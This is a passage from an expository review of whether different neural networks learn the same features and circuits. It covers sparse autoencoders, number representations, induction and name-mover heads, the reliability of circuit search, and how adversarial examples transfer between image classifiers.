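| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test: matched pairs that passed | 304 of 2,560 | 1,057 of 2,560 | 1,790 of 2,560 |
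| Control: matched pairs that passed | 54 of 512 | 230 of 512 | 356 of 512 |
| Control: shuffled pairs that passed | 0 of 1,536 | 0 of 1,536 | 0 of 1,536 |

None of the 4,608 shuffled pairs passed, so it can't be that the matched pairs passed only because removing any feature has much the same effect. But this baseline is fairly easy to beat, since two randomly paired features are unlikely to do the same thing. A harder baseline would pair each feature with its second-best match.

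The share of matched pairs that passed ranged from 12% to 70%. In the first setting, 512 pairs had encoder and decoder cosines both above 0.7, yet 208 of them failed. Ghosh and colleagues would probably have counted most of those pairs as shared features. A check that also used when and how strongly each feature was active made 23 to 34 errors per 2,560 pairs in predicting which would pass, compared with 57 to 86 for the cosines alone.

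A feature might fail the test because the other autoencoder has split it into several. Li tested this by replacing the single match with a weighted combination of all the other autoencoder's features. This raised the number of passing pairs only slightly, from 1,790 to 1,852 in the best setting. The result complicates Gerasimov and colleagues' account, though it comes from different models. Even if two dictionaries cover the same subspace, one may have no combination of features that is active at the right times to replace a feature from the other.

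### Separating the dictionary from the model

Gerasimov, Ghosh, Suvorikova, Li and their colleagues all compared dictionaries for a single network, so their results aren't evidence for or against universality. They show how much dictionaries can be expected to disagree even when the model is the same, which limits the agreement any comparison between models could find.

One solution is to train many autoencoders on each model. Suppose a feature appears in 95% of the autoencoders trained on one model. If a second model represented the feature equally clearly, three autoencoders trained independently on that model would all miss it only about once in 8,000 cases (0.05³). Its absence from all three would be good evidence that the models differ. Researchers would have to use the same score to match features within a model and between models, which rules out comparing raw directions.

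Another solution is to use one dictionary for both models, as McCann did for separately trained copies of Pythia. Many features still failed to match, and differences between dictionaries can't explain why. The rotation may have been imperfect, the dictionary may have fitted peculiarities of the run it came from, or the models may really differ.

### Numbers in different language models

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of unreliable dictionaries by studying features specified in advance. It applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a sequence into waves, to the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999 to look for repeating patterns. A spike at period 10 means that part of the embedding repeats every ten numbers, so it depends on the last digit.

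Spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 appeared in every system trained on ordinary text. These included GPT-2, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, as well as language models with other architectures, such as Mamba, and older word embeddings, such as GloVe. The periods were much more consistent than the frequencies learned by networks trained on modular addition, which varied from run to run. One likely reason for this consistency is that people write numbers in base ten and presumably mention round ones more often. The spikes also appeared in a count of how often each number occurred in the training text.

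Fu and colleagues then asked whether the embeddings separate numbers by their remainders. They trained a linear probe, a classifier that uses weighted sums of an embedding's entries, to predict each number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10. The models had about 300 million parameters and were all trained on the same 10 billion tokens. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, a transformer scored 96 for division by 2 and 85 for division by 10. Gated DeltaNet, a newer design that processes text in sequence, scored 95 and 78. An LSTM, an older sequential design, did no better than guessing, although its spike at period 10 was larger than the transformer's.

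A simplified version of Fu and colleagues' own construction shows how this is possible. Suppose two models each represent the numbers from 0 to 7 with a single value:

| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Model 2 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 | 30 | 31 |

In both models, the odd numbers are on average 1 higher than the even ones, so the spike at period 2 has the same size. In Model 1, a cutoff of 0.5 separates odd from even perfectly. In Model 2, the odd and even numbers alternate, and the best cutoff classifies only five of the eight correctly. With 1,000 numbers arranged in the same way, the best cutoff would get 501 right.

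The general reason is that the spike measures only how far apart the group means are. For N numbers, the total power at period T and its harmonics is N times the average squared distance between each group's mean and the overall mean. A linear probe's accuracy also depends on how widely the numbers within each group are spread, and in which directions. Fu and colleagues prove that a probe can't beat guessing if the power is zero, but that its accuracy can be arbitrarily close to guessing however large the spike is. In the LSTM, the variation within groups obscured the periodic signal because it was large in the same directions.

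They also varied the training conditions to find out what produces separable groups:

- Data: when they replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random according to the numbers' overall frequencies, the transformer developed the same spikes but its probe scores fell to the level of guessing. Scores also fell when they moved numbers into unrelated text, limited how many numbers appeared together or shortened the context.
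- Architecture: the LSTM failed on data from which the transformer and Gated DeltaNet learned separable groups, but it improved when the researchers added connections that let information skip layers.
- Optimizer: changing the procedure that updates the weights left the spikes in place but changed the probe scores.
- Tokenizer: this is the program that divides text into tokens. In models trained only on addition, numbers split over several tokens led to circular representations. If each number was a single token, the result depended on the optimizer.

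The optimizer result is the most direct challenge to strong universality, because the architecture and the data stayed the same. However, Fu and colleagues found nearly perfect scores for division by 2, 5 and 10 in existing language models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, which suggests that language models commonly represent the remainders in a form that a linear probe can use. A researcher who checked only for Fourier spikes would have wrongly concluded that the LSTM does too. A high probe score can also mislead, because it shows that the information is available but not that the model uses it. Two models with equally separable embeddings could still add numbers by different methods, and finding out would require tracing the circuits that use the embeddings.

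## Comparing circuits in language models

Most studies of circuits in language models begin with attention heads, because they are the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the text. To complete a name that appeared earlier, for example, a model must move the name from that earlier position to the current one.

### How an induction head works

At every position, an attention head computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To produce its output at one position, it takes the dot product of that position's query with the key at each position so far, then converts the results into weights that add up to 1. For example, dot products of 3, 0 and 0 become weights of 91%, 4.5% and 4.5%. The head adds up the values using these weights and adds the result to the residual stream. Queries and keys therefore determine which positions the head copies information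 from, and values determine what it copies.

An induction head continues a sequence that has already appeared. Suppose a model splits the name "Dursley" into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". The text has mentioned Mr Dursley once and has now reached "Mr D" again. Two heads in different layers together predict "urs":

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head gives most of its weight to the position just before the current one. At "urs", it adds the information that the preceding token was "D".
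2. In a later layer, the induction head's key at "urs" contains this information. Its query at the second "D" matches positions that follow an earlier "D", so "urs" gets most of the weight.
3. The induction head copies "urs" to the current position, which raises the probability that the model predicts "urs" next.

Induction heads work on any tokens, including random ones, so Olsson and colleagues identified them by their behaviour on repeated random sequences. A head qualified if it attended to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token and made the model more likely to predict that token.

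### Induction heads in models of different sizes

Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers, including a series of six with 13 million to 13 billion parameters. Every model with at least two layers developed induction heads, abruptly and early in training. In the same short period, the models became much better at using earlier text, as measured by how much lower their loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. This difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. Before the change, the models typically gave the correct token at most 1.16 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th; afterwards, they gave it about 1.5 times as much.

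One-layer models did neither, as expected if the circuit requires two heads in sequence. When Olsson and colleagues let each head also use the previous token's key, one-layer models improved in the same way and deeper models improved earlier.

This is strong evidence that the behaviour recurs across sizes, but the evidence for the circuit covers fewer models. The researchers traced the weights in small models made only of attention layers, and said they could not yet do so in models that also had ordinary neurons. They trained each model only once, so the series doesn't show how much the results depend on the random seed.

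To check part of the result, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found induction heads in two-layer models and replaced their attention weights with idealised ones. The idealised weights recovered 99% of the performance lost by removing the previous-token head. For the induction head, they recovered about 65%, or 75% when the idealised version could also match two preceding tokens.

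In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second circuit with the same behaviour. Suppose the first "D" is at position 2 and "urs" is at position 3. At the second "D", an earlier head attends to the first "D" and copies its position, 2. The induction head then shifts this by one and attends to position 3. The earlier head acts at the second "D" in this circuit, whereas it acts at "urs" in the first.

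Both circuits contain an induction head, so they would look the same in a behavioural test. The same kind of head can therefore recur across models even if the wiring differs. However, GPT-2 isn't a clean counterexample to strong universality. It adds positional information to the residual stream, and the models in Olsson and colleagues' main study didn't, so they couldn't have formed the second circuit.

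### Comparisons across tasks, training and architectures

Researchers soon looked for other recurring circuits. Merullo and colleagues (2023) compared tasks within a model and reported that related tasks share components. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites this finding. Sharing within one model makes a circuit more useful to know about, but it doesn't show that another model has the same circuit.

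In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues compared Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters throughout training. One of their four tasks was indirect object identification, a standard test. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". For each model and stage of training, they searched for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

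The types of head that performed the task appeared after similar amounts of training at every model size. Name-mover heads, which copy the correct name to the end of the sentence, appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens. Individual heads later weakened and others took over their roles, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. The algorithm was also similar across model sizes, though larger models used more components.

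The same type of head can affect performance differently in different models. Copy suppression heads lower the probability of words that have already appeared. In the original GPT-2 circuit, they hurt performance by suppressing the correct name, but in Pythia they helped by suppressing the wrong one. Tigges and colleagues scored heads for types that earlier researchers had described, so their method was better suited to finding known types than new ones. The models they studied also all came from one family.

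*Towards Universality* (2024) compared transformers with Mamba, which has no attention heads. Mamba continued repeated sequences by a similar mechanism, though the steps differed slightly. This suggests that the induction algorithm doesn't depend on attention. However, the two circuits can't be strictly the same because they have different parts.

### Attention heads across seeds

Comparing models that differ only in seed tests strong universality more directly. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) studied 26 transformer designs, training 50 copies of each design that had two to eight layers and five copies of each that had 12. They measured the similarity of two heads by the cosine between their attention weights on the same prompts. A head's stability was its similarity to its best match in the same layer of each other copy, averaged over those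 copies.

In one eight-layer design, average stability, which measures how closely heads match across copies with the same design and data, was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. The least stable layer was also near the middle in other designs with eight or 12 layers. Switching the optimizer from Adam to AdamW, which handles the penalty on large weights differently, made heads in the deeper models more stable but barely changed how well the models predicted text.

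A stability of 0.70 is hard to interpret without a chance baseline. Attention weights are never negative, so unrelated heads can have a high cosine similarity. For example, if two heads each give 60% of their weight to the first token and 40% to one other token, different for each head, their cosine similarity is 0.69. The high scores in early and late layers may also be less impressive than they look, because heads in those layers resembled other heads in the same layer, which makes a close match easy to find.

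Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream was more stable than the heads, but they measured the stream's stability with CKA, so the two scores aren't on the same scale. They also compared only where heads get their information, but two heads with identical attention weights can copy different things. Neither measure shows how the heads connect.

### Content, location and organisation

Two models might have circuits that are similar in one aspect and different in another. Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, examined three such aspects separately in two code-writing models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B. The study covered 58 programming concepts in Python and 57 in Rust, such as loops and imports.

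Wilam uses "circuit" for a set of active neurons and doesn't trace the connections between them. For each concept, Wilam wrote prompts that contained it in varied code and kept the neurons that were active on all of them. Other prompts contained the same keyword without its usual function, for example in a comment. If 200 neurons are always active for a real "for" loop, and 150 of these are also always active when "for" appears in a comment, the remaining 50 are specific to the concept and its concept fraction is 25%.

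The results differed by aspect:

- Content: the two models largely agreed on which concepts had high fractions. The rank correlation was 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust.
- Location: concept fractions peaked around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek, for both languages.
- Organisation: for six Python keywords, including "import" and "break", Qwen had a burst of active neurons in layers 2 and 3. DeepSeek had almost none until layers 10 to 12, after which the number rose smoothly.

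Wilam concludes that universality holds for content but not for location or organisation. If that is right, a list of concepts found in one model would be a useful guide to another, but researchers would have to search again for the layers that represent them.

The agreement on content may come partly from the programming languages themselves. Wilam found that the fraction depends on how ambiguous a keyword is, and "for" is equally ambiguous for both models. An untrained network might therefore produce some of the same ranking. The other two results are sensitive to the threshold for calling a neuron active, which was an activation magnitude above 0.5 in every layer of both models. If one model has larger activations in its early layers, more of its neurons will count as active there. With only two models, the study can't show whether the differences come from architecture, data or seed.

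### The heads that a task depends on

Finding the expected type of head in a model does not show that the model relies on it. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested for this reliance in three models that each use about a billion parameters per token: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parameters for each token. Xu selected heads by their attention patterns, replaced their outputs with averages and measured the change in accuracy. As a control, Xu did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

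The table shows the results for indirect object identification. S-inhibition heads attend to the repeated name (John, in the earlier example) and make the model less likely to predict it.

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token heads | −82 points | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover heads | +7 | −17 | −18 |
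| Random heads from the name-movers' layers | +2.7 | −9.6 | −0.5 |
| S-inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Random heads from the S-inhibition heads' layers | −4.4 | −6.6 | −10.6 |

The most important type of head was the previous-token head in Pythia, the S-inhibition head in OLMo and the name-mover in OLMoE. In Pythia, removing the name-movers raised accuracy, even though the best of them gave the correct name about 20 times as much weight as the other name, a much higher ratio than for any head in the other two models. Someone who looked only at attention patterns would have thought these heads were central to the circuit.

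Removing one head at a time can also hide a head's role. When Xu removed Pythia's name-movers and S-inhibition heads together, accuracy fell to 37.6%, and the model on average scored the wrong name higher than the right one. Pythia therefore seems to have a second route to the answer. The three models may be more alike than they appear in the table, with each relying on a different one of several routes.

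The difference was clearer on a task that required a later year than the one in the prompt. Removing the five heads with the most relevant attention pattern lowered accuracy by 69 points in Pythia, 5 in OLMoE and 1 in OLMo, while removing random heads had almost no effect. Across four tasks and three models, Xu found no two task-model combinations in which the same type of head was most important and had a similar effect.

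These results count against the broad claim in *Zoom In* that analogous circuits form across models. They are weaker evidence against strong universality because the models differed in training data, architecture or both. The comparisons also included only one training run of each model, so some of the differences could come from the random seed.

The wording of the prompts may matter too. GPT-2 small, where researchers first described the circuit for indirect object identification, answered only 13% of Xu's prompts correctly.

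### Whether a model has one circuit for a task

Researchers who compare circuits between models assume that each model has a definite circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this assumption by changing the prompts while keeping the task the same, for example by rewriting sentences in the passive voice or adding a third person. They found a circuit for each variant and tried it on the others.

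They judged a circuit by its faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that it preserves when everything else is ablated. Suppose the full model scores the right answer 4 points above the wrong one, the model with the whole circuit ablated scores it 1 point below, and the circuit alone scores it 3 points above. The circuit restores 4 of the 5 points lost, so its faithfulness is 0.8. They counted a transfer as failed if the transferred circuit was less faithful than the variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise would explain.

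The table covers 136 pairs of variants in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In entity binding, the model has to recall which object is in which box.

| Task | Both circuits transferred | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

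Some circuits transferred very poorly. In Qwen, for example, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but 0.27 on prompts about the eighth object. The totals mostly reflect entity binding, which accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs. When only one circuit in a pair transfers, it may contain the other's mechanism, or the two may partly overlap. Only the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are strong evidence of separate mechanisms.

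Rai and colleagues also showed that a faithful circuit can combine two mechanisms. In Llama, the circuit for addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, and the circuit for entity binding had a faithfulness of 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on an equal mixture of both tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Only 28% of its connections belonged to both single-task circuits.

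The circuits found in two models could differ because of the prompts used to find them. If both models have the same two mechanisms, but one uses the first on most prompts and the other uses the second, averaging over all prompts will produce different circuits. Researchers should compare the models on each prompt variant separately, and check that a circuit found on one variant works on the others before treating it as the model's circuit for the task.

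Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits can look different even when the computation is the same. They studied the copying of repeated sequences in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They sorted tokens into four bands by how often each occurred in the training data and added a mixed condition. They ran three searches for each condition in each model, which produced 75 circuits.

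Circuits for different bands had different connections, and circuits for rare tokens were larger. But connections that appeared in only one band's circuit also helped on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping activations between bands also suggested that the models used the same computation across bands. The researchers checked that their tests could detect a difference by training small transformers to follow two rules that used different components. The tests distinguished the two.

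Redundancy probably causes the differences. The search removed connections that seemed to have little effect. If two connections carry the same information, the model can lose either one but not both, so a small change in the prompts can determine which one the search keeps. Even repeated searches within one band gave different circuits. Comparing models by counting shared connections would make this variation look like a difference in mechanism.

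The two studies are compatible, because continuing a repeated sequence was the one task in Rai and colleagues' study on which every pair of circuits transferred. Both studies also found that counting shared connections is a poor way to compare mechanisms. In Rai and colleagues' data, the median overlap (shared connections as a fraction of all connections in either circuit) was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that didn't transfer.

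### How much the search method matters

Different search methods can find different circuits on the same model and prompts. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, applied two methods to six tasks in five models. Both methods estimate how much each component affects the answer, and the top 10% of components formed the circuit. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, compared with about 0.05 for two random selections of 10% of the components. Circuits that a single method found for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

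A study that used a different method on each model could report a large difference even if the models were identical. Using the same method on both could instead make different models appear similar, because the method may favour general-purpose components. With one method, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit, even though most of these circuits had passed a test against random components. A circuit for an unrelated task is therefore a useful control when comparing models, in addition to a random circuit.

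At the level of individual neurons, circuits were more specific to a task but less consistent. With the same method, neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up 3.9% of the circuit for a single example, while recurring heads and blocks of neurons made up 88.6%. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) reports a similar contrast in ESM-3, a model trained on protein sequences. Of the 180 heads that appeared in any of five searches, 149 appeared in at least four, compared with 3,394 of 9,461 neurons.

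Some circuit searches are highly repeatable. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated its search with three random seeds and different examples, and the average overlap in connections was between 0.86 and 1. If the circuits of two separately trained models overlapped by only 0.4 under that procedure, noise in the search would be unlikely to explain the difference.

### A decisive test for circuits

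This evidence best fits weak universality. Researchers described previous-token, induction, name-mover and S-inhibition heads in small models, then found that heads of these types affect performance in other models, in different combinations, as one would expect if models share a common family of parts. However, the evidence covers only a few simple tasks, and a study that searches only for known types of head can't show how much of each circuit consists of unknown types.

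Strong universality has less support. Xu's results are hard to reconcile with it if it is meant to cover models with different designs and data. For models that differ only in seed, it remains open. Bali and colleagues had suitable models but compared attention patterns, while the studies that intervened on circuits didn't use models that differed only in seed. A decisive test would combine the two:

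1. Train at least 20 copies of a model that differ only in seed. To test the broader claim as well, add copies with another architecture and other training data.
2. Choose one search method, one set of prompt variants and one level of detail in advance, and use them for every model.
3. Repeat the search several times on each model with different examples. Keep the connections that recur, and use the agreement between repeats as the ceiling for agreement between models.
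4. Match heads between models by what they do, since their positions may differ. Compare the matches with random circuits that have the same number and types of components in the same layers, and with circuits for unrelated tasks.
5. Remove the matched heads in every model, separately and in groups, to find out whether the models depend on them and whether they have backups.
6. Block only the connections between matched heads, leaving the heads themselves in place.

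The last step would test whether the models share the same wiring as well as the same kinds of heads. Researchers could stop the induction head's keys from receiving the previous-token head's output. This should disable the first induction circuit but not the second one that Olsson and colleagues saw in GPT-2. If all 20 models stopped copying, that would be good evidence for strong universality, at least for this circuit. If some kept copying, they would have the same kind of head but different wiring.

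## Adversarial inputs that fool more than one model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), after finding that barely visible changes could make AlexNet classify various photographs as ostriches. They also found that adversarial examples made for one network often fooled others, an effect researchers call transfer.

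When a change made to fool model A also fools model B, the two models may rely on common features, which would support universality. This transfer would be a convenient test because it doesn't require matching neurons or training dictionaries. But models can fail on the same input for several reasons, only some of which involve shared internal features.

### Why slight alignment is enough

The gradient of a model's loss lists how quickly the loss rises as each input value increases. A small step along the gradient raises the loss as fast as possible. Let g_A and g_B be the loss gradients of models A and B on the same image. A step of length e along g_A raises A's loss by about e‖g_A‖ and changes B's loss by about e‖g_B‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the gradients. This first-order approximation ignores curvature, so it is less accurate for longer steps.

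A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. Two random directions in a space that large are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of typical size 1/√150,528, or about 0.0026. If the gradients of models A and B have a cosine of 0.1, that is nearly 40 times the chance level, but only 1% of the squared length of one gradient lies along the other.

If both gradients have length 5 and the step has length 2, A's loss rises by about 10 and B's by about 1. A random step of the same length would typically change B's loss by 0.026. With the usual loss for classifiers, a rise of 1 can cut the probability of the right answer from 60% to 22%. A step of length 2 is also hard to see, since changing every input value by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, gives a step of length 3.9.

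This much alignment doesn't require shared high-level features, because the gradient for each input value is a single number that sums the effects of every path through the network. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives the example of changing a photograph of a dog so that a network classifies it as a plane. Planes usually appear against a blue sky, so following the gradient may make the picture bluer. Two networks that both use blue as a clue could share this part of the gradient even if one otherwise detected wings and the other runways.

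A cosine of 0.1 would also be less surprising than the comparison with random directions implies. If the gradients of unrelated image networks all lay within the same 1,000 dimensions, their cosine would typically have a magnitude of 0.03 by chance, and 0.1 would be only about three times as large.

Experiments support the first-order account. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) compared classifiers that distinguish handwritten eights from nines, and found that the more closely two classifiers' gradients aligned, the more similar their adversarial examples were. Transfer also depended on the size of the target's gradient. *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* (Adam, Smirnov and colleagues, 2019) uses gradient size to explain why adversarial examples can transfer better from one model to another than in reverse. If model B's gradient is five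 times as long as model A's, a step along A's gradient changes B's loss five times as much as an equal step along B's gradient changes A's loss.

Gradient alignment between networks also depends on how they were trained. *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss* (2019) found matching clusters of gradients in two ordinary networks. The match disappeared if either network was trained with an extra objective that kept different categories mixed together in its hidden layers, and adversarial examples became harder to transfer.

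### The first experiments on transfer

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples transfer between networks trained on different images. They split 60,000 images of handwritten digits in half, trained networks 1 and 2 on the first half and network 3 on the second, and made adversarial examples for each network. Networks 1 and 3 had the same design, while network 2 had wider layers. The table shows the error rates after the researchers enlarged the changes to the images to a standard size.

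| Examples made to fool | Errors by network 1 (first half) | Errors by network 2 (first half) | Errors by network 3 (second half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Network 2 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Network 3 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| None (random noise of the same size) | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Shared training images made a large difference. Examples made for network 2 fooled network 1, which was trained on the same half of the images, 96% of the time. They fooled network 3, which had the same design as network 1 but was trained on the other half, only 22% of the time. Transfer between the halves was still far above the level for random noise, so shared images can't be the whole explanation. However, the two halves came from one collection, so they had the same labels, kinds of digits and quirks of preparation.

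An earlier experiment in the same paper shows why a transfer rate needs a baseline. A simple linear classifier misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered images and 21.1% of the images altered to fool a network with two hidden layers, so the alterations did not raise its error rate.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, changing each input by e in whichever direction increases the error changes the output by e × m × n. For example, with 150,528 inputs, weights of average size 0.01 and changes of 0.007, the output changes by about 10.5. On this account, adversarial examples fill broad regions instead of isolated points, and a change transfers to another model if it has a positive dot product with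 that model's gradient and is large enough.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" hypothesizes that models often agree on the wrong answer because networks all resemble the linear classifier that the same training set would produce. The test used adversarial examples made for a network with hidden layers. When that network and a linear classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. A third model, which responds only to inputs near stored examples and is much less linear, agreed with the network 54.3% of the time when both were wrong. If all nine wrong digits were equally likely, independent errors would agree about 11% of the time, though the true chance level is probably higher because some digits are easy to confuse.

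This result seriously weakens the inference that models share features because adversarial examples transfer between them. A linear classifier has no hidden layers, so it can't share hidden features or circuits with a network that has them, yet it made many of the same mistakes as such a network. At most, the two models were sensitive to some of the same pixel patterns. The linear explanation may not extend to larger networks, however. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025) cites a 2017 finding by Liu and colleagues that it did not hold for models trained on ImageNet.

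### Non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) reported the main experiment in favour of shared features in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They proposed that photographs contain patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the label. Separate networks learn these patterns because they are useful, so a change that disrupts them fools many networks at once.

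For a task with two labels, y = 1 and y = −1, "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" calls a feature f useful if the average of y × f(x) over images x is positive. The feature is robust if this average stays positive when an adversary makes the worst permitted change to every image. For example, suppose the average is 0.5. If an adversary can lower it by at most 0.2, the average stays positive at 0.3, so the feature is robust. If an adversary can lower it by 0.8, the average becomes −0.3, so the feature points to the wrong label on average and is non-robust.

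To test whether non-robust features are real patterns in the data, they built a training set that looks mislabelled to people:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories.
2. They changed each training photograph slightly so that the classifier assigned it to a different, target category.
3. They relabelled the photograph with the target category. In one version, the target was random. In another, it depended on the original category, so that every dog might get the label "frog".
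4. They trained a new network on the relabelled photographs and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

The new network classified 63.3% of test photographs correctly after training with random targets and 43.7% after training with fixed targets, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training. Guessing would give 10%. On a simplified version of ImageNet, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%, compared with 96.6%.

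The version with fixed targets is more convincing. A network that learned only what people can see in those photographs would label every real dog a frog and get almost everything wrong. The trained network reached 43.7% accuracy, so it must have learned from the tiny changes, and what it learned must also work on ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that with random targets, a small part of the accuracy can come from robust features that leak into the changes.

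They then connected these features to transfer by training five architectures on a relabelled set made with a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. The architectures that learned more from this set were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples after ordinary training. One would expect this if transfer depends on shared non-robust features, but with only five architectures, the pattern might instead reflect how closely each design resembles a ResNet-50.

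Ilyas and colleagues define "feature" more broadly than *Zoom In* does, counting any function from an image to a number, whether or not a network has a neuron or direction for it. Their experiment is good evidence that separate networks use the same patterns in photographs, but the networks could detect those patterns with different internal features and circuits.

### Adversarial examples that do not transfer

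Nakkiran replied in *Distill* that some adversarial examples are "just bugs" of a particular network. He searched for image changes that fooled one network but not ten others with the same design and different starting weights. He then tested the changed images on a newly trained network and repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets. The table gives the results when the change to each pixel was limited.

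| | Standard adversarial examples | Nakkiran's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fooled the original network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fooled a new network in the same way | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy on true labels after training on relabelled photographs | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Accuracy on shifted labels (dogs called frogs) | 40.4% | 75.9% |

A network trained on Nakkiran's examples learned to call dogs frogs, as a person would if taught from the same examples. It learned almost nothing about real photographs from the adversarial changes to the images.

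He also built a dataset with no non-robust features, by any definition he considered reasonable. Every image was almost entirely black or white, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple rule could classify the images correctly even if an adversary changed each pixel by 0.9. But a network trained until it fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost every test image when each pixel was changed by 0.01.

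Ilyas and colleagues answered that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also saw Nakkiran's results as support for their account of transfer, because a new network learned nothing useful from the examples that failed to transfer. Their reading seems right. Together, the two experiments suggest that standard adversarial examples transfer largely because they exploit patterns in the data, but that each network also has its own weaknesses.

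Nakkiran's networks differed only in their random starting weights, so those individual weaknesses are relevant to strong universality. If the networks had exactly the same features and circuits, apart from the order and scale of their neurons, they would compute the same function and every adversarial example would transfer. The results rule this out, but the networks could still have very similar features, because an adversary can add up tiny differences over thousands of input values, just as it can add up tiny similarities.

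### Networks trained to resist attack

In adversarial training, a network learns from adversarial examples paired with their correct labels, which discourages it from using non-robust features. If such features account for much of the variation between networks, adversarially trained networks should be more alike than ordinary ones.

Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022) tested this in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, after dealing with a problem like that of Olah and colleagues' fur and dog-body detectors. Jones illustrates the problem in a blog post, *a better index of similarity*, with one network that detects cats' ears and another that detects cats' tails. Because ears and tails usually appear together, the researchers separate them by starting with a picture from another category, such as a toucan, and adjusting it until the network's activations match those for a photograph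 of a cat. If the network relies on tails, this would produce a toucan with a cat's tail, which would not activate the other network's ear detector.

On ordinary ImageNet photographs, nine architectures had an average CKA of 0.67. Similarity was much lower on the adjusted images, so the first score seems to overstate how much the networks rely on the same features. But similarity between architectures rose as the networks became more robust. Jones therefore proposed a modified universality hypothesis, in which diverse architectures converge on similar features under a strong enough constraint, such as robustness. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) independently introduced the same measure and also found high agreement between different architectures after adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

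Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, repeated the comparison with four similarity measures and three datasets. On the adjusted images, more robust models had more similar representations in every dataset. On ordinary images, all four measures rose with robustness for the full ImageNet, but only the measure based on nearest neighbours rose significantly for CIFAR-10 and a 100-category subset of ImageNet.

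The networks' answers were a bigger problem for the hypothesis. On ordinary images, robust networks agreed with one another less often than standard networks did. Their lower accuracy explains at most part of this, since agreement was well below the maximum possible given their differences in accuracy. Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement to the final layer, which turns the representation into a category. When they replaced this layer with a newly trained one, the robust networks agreed more often than standard networks did, even though their accuracy fell.

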